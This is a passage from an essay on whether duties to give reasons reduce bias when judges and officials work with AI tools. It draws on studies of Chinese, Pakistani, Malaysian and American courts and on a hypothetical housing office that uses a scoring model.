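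Giving reasons helped people pay attention to size, but it did almost nothing to reduce the influence of party loyalty. Weighing costs and benefits reduced people's support for their own party's policies, apparently because they tried to do it, whether or not they did it correctly. This weighing helped with gains and losses mainly when people also gave reasons. Officials might respond differently, since they face much heavier requirements than the people in these experiments.

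Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure reduces a bias only if it interrupts the thinking that produces the bias. Someone who favours her party's policy can list arguments for it without questioning her preference. An officer who dislikes an applicant could do the same, and Liu and Li found biased judges using legal techniques that would give her plenty of arguments. Having her complete a points sheet before she writes anything might interrupt that thinking more effectively than giving her a blank box for reasons.

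### When someone else writes the reasons

In these experiments, the person who decided also wrote the reasons, but many judges delegate the writing, as American judges do when they ask law clerks to draft their opinions. In an experiment in Liu's 2018 article, delegating the writing reinforced judges' biases. This makes sense if writing reasons helps by making judges reconsider. A judge who delegates the writing doesn't get the chance to discover that her decision is hard to defend, and she then receives a competent defence of it.

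Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen, China, where the judge first decides the case, a language model then writes reasoning to support the decision, and the judge revises that reasoning. They expect courts to keep this order however good the models become, because judges remain responsible for the outcome. They also think this order may amplify judges' errors by reinforcing what the judges already believe.

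Their own experiment with judges produced what they call "mixed evidence", so the danger is plausible but not established. There is some reason to expect software to be worse than a clerk in this respect. A clerk who has to defend a weak decision may tell the judge that it can't be justified convincingly in writing. A language model can usually produce a competent argument for either side, as the models that changed their conclusions about American appeals showed. Liu told the HKU Bulletin, in *Technology in the Courtroom*, that with such a convenient tool "you may be less likely to write and think thoroughly".

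Shenzhen's AI-assisted trial system assisted with more than 600,000 cases in its first two years, and 23 courts in 11 provinces are now trying out its functions, according to a Chinese news report, Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026). Zheng (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that each judge in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, or about three every working day, which was 249 more than the year before. The court presents this as a gain in efficiency, and it is one for people waiting for a judgment, but some of the time saved may be time that judges used to spend discovering problems with their decisions.

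An experiment in Pakistan had more favourable results for judges working with a language model. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received an AI assistant and training in using it, another received the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and the third took the course without the assistant. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved about 1,850 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly.

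The Pakistani judges mostly used the assistant to clarify legal concepts and support their drafting. Their training encouraged them to use it to improve and summarise text rather than write whole documents, so they probably did more of the reasoning themselves than the Shenzhen process requires. The results also do not show whether the decisions were less biased. A losing party may be less likely to appeal because the judgment is right, or because a model has made a poor judgment sound convincing.

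### Alerts about unusual judgments

Software can also determine who has to give reasons. Chinese courts used to make judges get their superiors' approval before issuing a judgment. The Supreme People's Court ended this general practice to protect judges from interference, but worried that judges would decide similar cases differently. Meng Yu and Guodong Du, who run a website about Chinese law, explain in The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* that the Supreme People's Court told courts to compare new cases with earlier ones and to supervise judges whose rulings conflicted with them.

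Some courts then tried to automate the supervision. If a judgment differs greatly from those in similar cases, the software sends a warning to the judge's superiors, who can investigate. When Yu and Du wrote in 2019, courts mainly used this to monitor criminal sentences. Judges told them that the "similar" cases the systems found were often not similar enough to be useful. A system with this fault could flag a judge for departing from cases that weren't comparable.

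Wu Yuhao makes the best case for such alerts in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (2021), a study of the limits of sentencing discretion. Wu analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, assault and traffic offences. The identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges sentenced much as their colleagues did. Only a few departed markedly from the usual sentences, and even fewer did so for several types of offence. Wu would leave most judges' discretion alone and examine the outliers.

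This is a more modest proposal than questioning every unusual sentence a judge imposes, and it would identify a housing officer who is harsher than her colleagues even if her applicants never learn of the difference. But like any comparison with the average judge, it would not show that her colleagues are right.

Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork and court documents, describes a much broader practice in some courts, where software warns judges when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and sometimes proposes a correction. Judges must justify the difference to the court's leadership before they can proceed. Court authorities often define which cases count as similar. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province called their drafting software "multiple-choice justice". Luo reports that judges start from the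 outcome the system recommends and look for precedents to support it.

If that is typical, the duty to give reasons is producing the kind of reasoning it should prevent. A judge who agrees with the software can write a justification for an outcome she did not choose, and only a judge who disagrees has to persuade anyone. Luo's short summary gives no figure for how many judges work this way, so it is better evidence of how the pressure operates than of how widespread it is. But it fits Fan's (2025) study of judges under digital surveillance, *被敞视的法官*, which argues that court leaders can now follow a judge's work at every stage, not only before or after a judgment, and that this encourages a merely formal uniformity.

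In 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI had a role in every verdict, Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. That role could be transcribing a hearing or finding a statute, so the statement does not mean that every Chinese judge has to answer deviation alerts.

Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told China's legislature in March that AI must only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. By November the court was drafting national rules on AI-assisted trials. Its account of two consultation meetings, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), says participants agreed that judges must lead and that courts must put the quality of judgments ahead of efficiency.

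These principles address the fear that software will replace judges, but they do little to reduce the pressure on judges to follow it. A judge who is solely responsible for a sentence may be more reluctant to depart from the software, because she would have to defend both the sentence and her decision to ignore a warning.

Shanghai's "206" system, which supports both prosecutors and judges, shows how hard it can be to interpret agreement. According to Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with the system's help and 65.6% of those they recommended without it. The system may have improved the recommendations, or it may have made prosecutors and judges start from the same number. Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that prosecutors found it very difficult to depart from the system's number once they had seen it,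 even when the facts might have warranted a different sentence.

### Reasons for overruling a recommendation

In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using software that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape, leaving the final decision to the judge. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2022 that judges had followed the recommendation in about a third of cases. In the other cases, some judges had given lighter sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and some had given harsher ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent.

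A recommendation does not by itself make judges conform. An officer should be able to give mitigating circumstances as a reason for departing from one, because they are facts about the case that the software may have missed. But a judge who cites deterrence because she thinks sentences for drug possession are generally too low disagrees with the policy behind the recommendation, and her reason would apply to the next defendant too.

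Some American bail laws explicitly require judges to give reasons. In New Jersey, a judge who releases a defendant on terms that depart from a risk assessment's recommendation must explain the departure in the release order. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason for doing otherwise.

The law changed Kentucky judges' behaviour less than its supporters had hoped. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants. A duty to give reasons does little to discourage bad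 overrides if judges can satisfy it with a reason such as "flight risk", which takes seconds to write and fits almost anyone.

The case for discouraging overrides depends on how often judges are right to make them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined this for bail judges, using methods that allow for the selective labels problem. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

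This is strong evidence against leaving overrides entirely to each judge's discretion, but also a reason not to ban them. An ideal rule would stop most judges from overriding the algorithm and leave the best ones free to do so. A duty to give reasons would not obviously achieve this. The best judges may be able to explain what they know that the algorithm does not, but confident judges with poor judgement can also write fluent reasons.

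### Which overrides the duty discourages

The housing office's earlier figures show what is at stake. The model was right in 100 of its 150 disagreements with officers. Suppose that officers would overrule the model in all 150, and that having to write reasons makes them give up on 60 of these. The effect depends on which 60 they are:

| Which overrides officers give up | Wrong overrides avoided | Right overrides lost | Effect on mistakes |
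|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those they cannot defend | 50 | 10 | 40 fewer |
| A random selection, because officers are busy | 40 | 20 | 20 fewer |
| Mostly those that are hard to put into words | 20 | 40 | 20 more |

Even the random selection reduces mistakes without anyone thinking harder, because officers who skip an override to avoid paperwork leave more decisions to the model, which is usually right when the two disagree. The same paperwork would harm people with eviction notices, because officers were right in 20 of the 30 disagreements over their cases. The office would do better to require reasons for overriding the model in ordinary cases and for following it when someone faces eviction.

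If only officers who disagree with the model must give reasons, the office is presuming that the model is right until someone shows otherwise. The model may be accurate enough to justify that, but the office should have checked. An officer who follows a wrong score can also blame the system, as Wu and Lin found people could in Shanghai, while one who overrules it has given reasons under her own name. If her manager counts overrides when deciding on promotions, she may follow the model even when she could easily defend overruling it. Requiring reasons in a random sample of the cases where officers agree with the model would make agreement a less attractive way to avoid giving them.

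The timing is easier to get right. Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI, and a housing officer could likewise record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's score. She would then write her own reasons while she was still free to change her mind. Liu's results weakly support this arrangement. If she decides first and has a language model write the letter, the office will probably get no better decisions, only more polished letters that applicants would find harder to challenge.

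It also matters what the office asks her to write. A stock phrase is harder to use if she is asked what information she had that the model lacked than if she is asked why she overruled it. Officials who depart from an earlier decision face a similar legal requirement, since they usually have to point to a relevant difference or an error. An officer who has learned that the applicant's savings are owed to a landlord can say so in a sentence, and a colleague can check it.

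An officer who thinks that no family should have to spend its last savings to avoid homelessness will find that question harder to answer. She may be right even if she has no information that the model lacked. She objects to the weight the office gives to savings, so requiring her to find something unusual about each applicant would encourage her to invent it. The office needs to let her say openly that she disagrees with the policy, and someone with the authority to change it has to read what she writes.
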